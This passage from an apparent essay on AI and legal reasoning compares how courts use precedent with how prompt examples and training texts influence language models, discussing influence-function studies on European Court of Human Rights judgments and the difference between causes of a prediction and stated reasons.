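| Stronger than the new one | 40.0 | 34.6 | 6.4 |
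| Weaker than the new one | 76.7 | 58.5 | 32.1 |

The extreme results roughly fit *a fortiori* reasoning, by which the company should approve the new request if it approved weaker ones and deny it if it denied stronger ones. The fit is loose because many of the past requests differed from the new one on another part of the policy. Similarity to the new request also mattered, since changing the recorded decisions had no detectable effect when the past requests were near-copies of a different request under the same policy.

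Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna also moved towards the recorded decisions, but Yao and colleagues found no such effect for Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol. The lack of effect isn't necessarily a fault, since the prompt told the models to apply the written policy, and some of the recorded decisions were wrong under it. All six Claude and GPT models did respond to the facts of past requests shown without decisions, approving fewer new requests when the past ones were stronger. The stronger requests may have revealed what the new one lacked, or may simply have made it look worse.

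The experiment weakens the assumption that a model shown a decided case will treat it as a court would. Telling DeepSeek to ignore the past decisions recorded in its prompt only reduced their effect, from 39.0 percentage points to 29.1. Because these decisions were in the prompt, the experiment isn't evidence about training texts.

### The cases that judges cite and the cases that influence a model

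In *Towards Explainability in Legal Outcome Prediction Models*, Valvoda and Cotterell (2024) compared legal citations directly with influence. They used judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, which decides whether a state has violated Articles of the European Convention on Human Rights. Their models read the facts of a case and predicted which of 14 Articles the court found violated. There were 8,344 training cases and 913 test cases. They extracted the names of the earlier cases that each judgment cited, and kept only training cases cited by a test case and test cases that cited a training case.

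They then used an influence function to score the effect of every training case on every test case, about 7.6 million pairs. They also sorted pairs into four types. A precedent counts as applied if the new case had the same outcome and as distinguished if it had the opposite one. It counts as positive if the court found a violation in the earlier case and as negative if someone had claimed a violation but the court found none. Because judges cite only some relevant cases, the researchers repeated the analysis with a broader set of precedents, taken from all earlier cases in which people had claimed violations of the same Articles.

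The table gives the rank correlations with influence for the model that came closest to the judges overall. That model used LEGAL-BERT, a small language model trained on legal text.

| Type of precedent | Cited pairs | Correlation, cited cases | Correlation, same Articles claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied, positive | 2,012 | 0.013 | 0.180 |
| Applied, negative | 296 | 0.003 | 0.027 |
| Distinguished, positive | 114 | −0.003 | −0.026 |
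| Distinguished, negative | 79 | −0.002 | −0.023 |

Valvoda and Cotterell tested four models. The "simple" ones predict only whether the court found a violation, and the "joint" ones also predict whether anyone claimed it. F1 measures the quality of the predictions, from 0 to 1. The other columns give correlations with all types of precedent together.

| Model | F1 | All test cases | Correctly predicted cases | Precedents that fit the model's own prediction |
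|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, BERT | 0.64 | 0.137 | 0.149 | 0.007 |
| Simple, LEGAL-BERT | 0.67 | 0.157 | 0.183 | 0.032 |
| Joint, BERT | 0.66 | 0.084 | 0.138 | 0.010 |
| Joint, LEGAL-BERT | 0.68 | 0.085 | 0.148 | 0.011 |

The model that predicted best was not the one that agreed most with the judges. For the last column, the researchers replaced the court's outcome with the model's own prediction, because a model that got the outcome wrong might have relied on precedents that supported its prediction. With this change, the correlations nearly vanished. Valvoda and Cotterell conclude that the models use precedent very differently from judges and do especially poorly on distinguished cases, where a judge has to see how two similar cases differ.

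Their numbers for cited cases look worse than they are. A correlation between a ranking and a yes-or-no label can't get close to 1 when almost every label is "no":

highest possible correlation = √(3 × share of "yes" × share of "no")

Only 2,012 of the 7.6 million pairs are cited, applied and positive, so even a perfect ranking would have a correlation of 0.028. The observed 0.013 is nearly half of that, and means that such a pair scored higher than a random other pair about 73% of the time. For the broader set, the maximum is 0.48, and the observed 0.180 corresponds to about 69%. The large gap between the two columns of correlations is therefore mostly due to the narrower set having far fewer pairs.

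But this agreement doesn't require any legal reasoning. An applied precedent has the same outcome as the new case by definition, and training on a case with the same outcome will usually make a classifier more likely to predict that outcome. A distinguished precedent has the opposite outcome, so it should usually push the model the other way, which would explain the negative correlations. The categories come from the outcomes alone, not from what the judges wrote, so a judge who cites an old case only for a general principle would appear to have distinguished it if the outcomes differed.

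In a separate test, the researchers used the influence scores to pick out the precedents for each case. They reached an F1 of 0.21 to 0.27, compared with 0.18 for guessing. The gain is small, but the task is hard. The winners of a similar competition on Canadian cases used systems built for the purpose and scored 0.19 one year and 0.37 the next.

Valvoda and Cotterell suggested building the search for precedents into the model. *Incorporating Precedents for Legal Judgement Prediction on European Court of Human Rights* (Santosh, Elganayni and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to the same court. Its model retrieves earlier cases with similar claims and combines their outcomes with its representation of the new case. For predicting violations, the F1 averaged over the Articles rose from 64.2% to 69.1%, with larger gains for Articles that had few cases. An explanation could then name cases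 the model used in its prediction, but the researchers left testing such explanations to later work.

### Causes, reasons and authority

A judge cites a case as a reason for a decision, and others can dispute that reason. A training text influences an answer by changing the model's parameters, and what the text states need not be a reason for the answer. No court would accept a biography of a different person named Alemayehu as evidence of where Alemayehu Shumye died, even if training on it helped the model name the city.

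Precedents also have authority, which depends on the court that made the decision. Reprinting a judgment a thousand times doesn't make it more binding. In training, by contrast, a claim on a thousand copied pages usually affects the model more than one careful source does. Developers can remove duplicates or give reliable sources more weight, but nothing in the training procedure itself gives one text the authority to overrule another.

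The most important difference may be that a language model has no stated rule. When a court distinguishes a case, it has to say which difference matters and keep the earlier decision intact. A language model that gives different answers to two similar questions doesn't have to do either, and any distinction it writes on request may not be faithful to how it produced the answers. *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) explains that in Horty's "reason model" of precedent, each past case includes the factors that the judge considered sufficient for the decision. Van Woerkom and colleagues use the result model instead because ordinary training examples don't fit the reason model.

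Defenders of the comparison can reply that the cases judges cite may not have caused their decisions either. A judge might reach a decision first and look for supporting cases afterwards. Santosh and colleagues decided against training their search on the court's citations partly because the person drafting a judgment may choose a case for its authority or familiarity, and can't cite every relevant one. They add that the court usually doesn't finalise its statement of the facts until it knows the outcome. Cases can also influence a decision without being cited in the judgment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lawyers in France regularly cite earlier cases to help the courts reach decisions, but the judgments don't mention them.

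The reply is good, and it also weakens Valvoda and Cotterell's conclusion. They compared the causes of a model's predictions with the reasons judges gave in public. A low correlation could mean that models and judges decide differently, or only that the causes of a decision differ from the reasons stated for it, which might be true of the judges too.

But even a citation that a judge adds after deciding commits the court to a reason, which the losing side can attack on appeal and other courts may have to apply. A company that shows a training text next to a chatbot's answer makes no such commitment, and if a reader proves that the text is irrelevant, the model goes on answering as before. Such texts could still justify an answer, as citations justify a ruling, but only if they support it.
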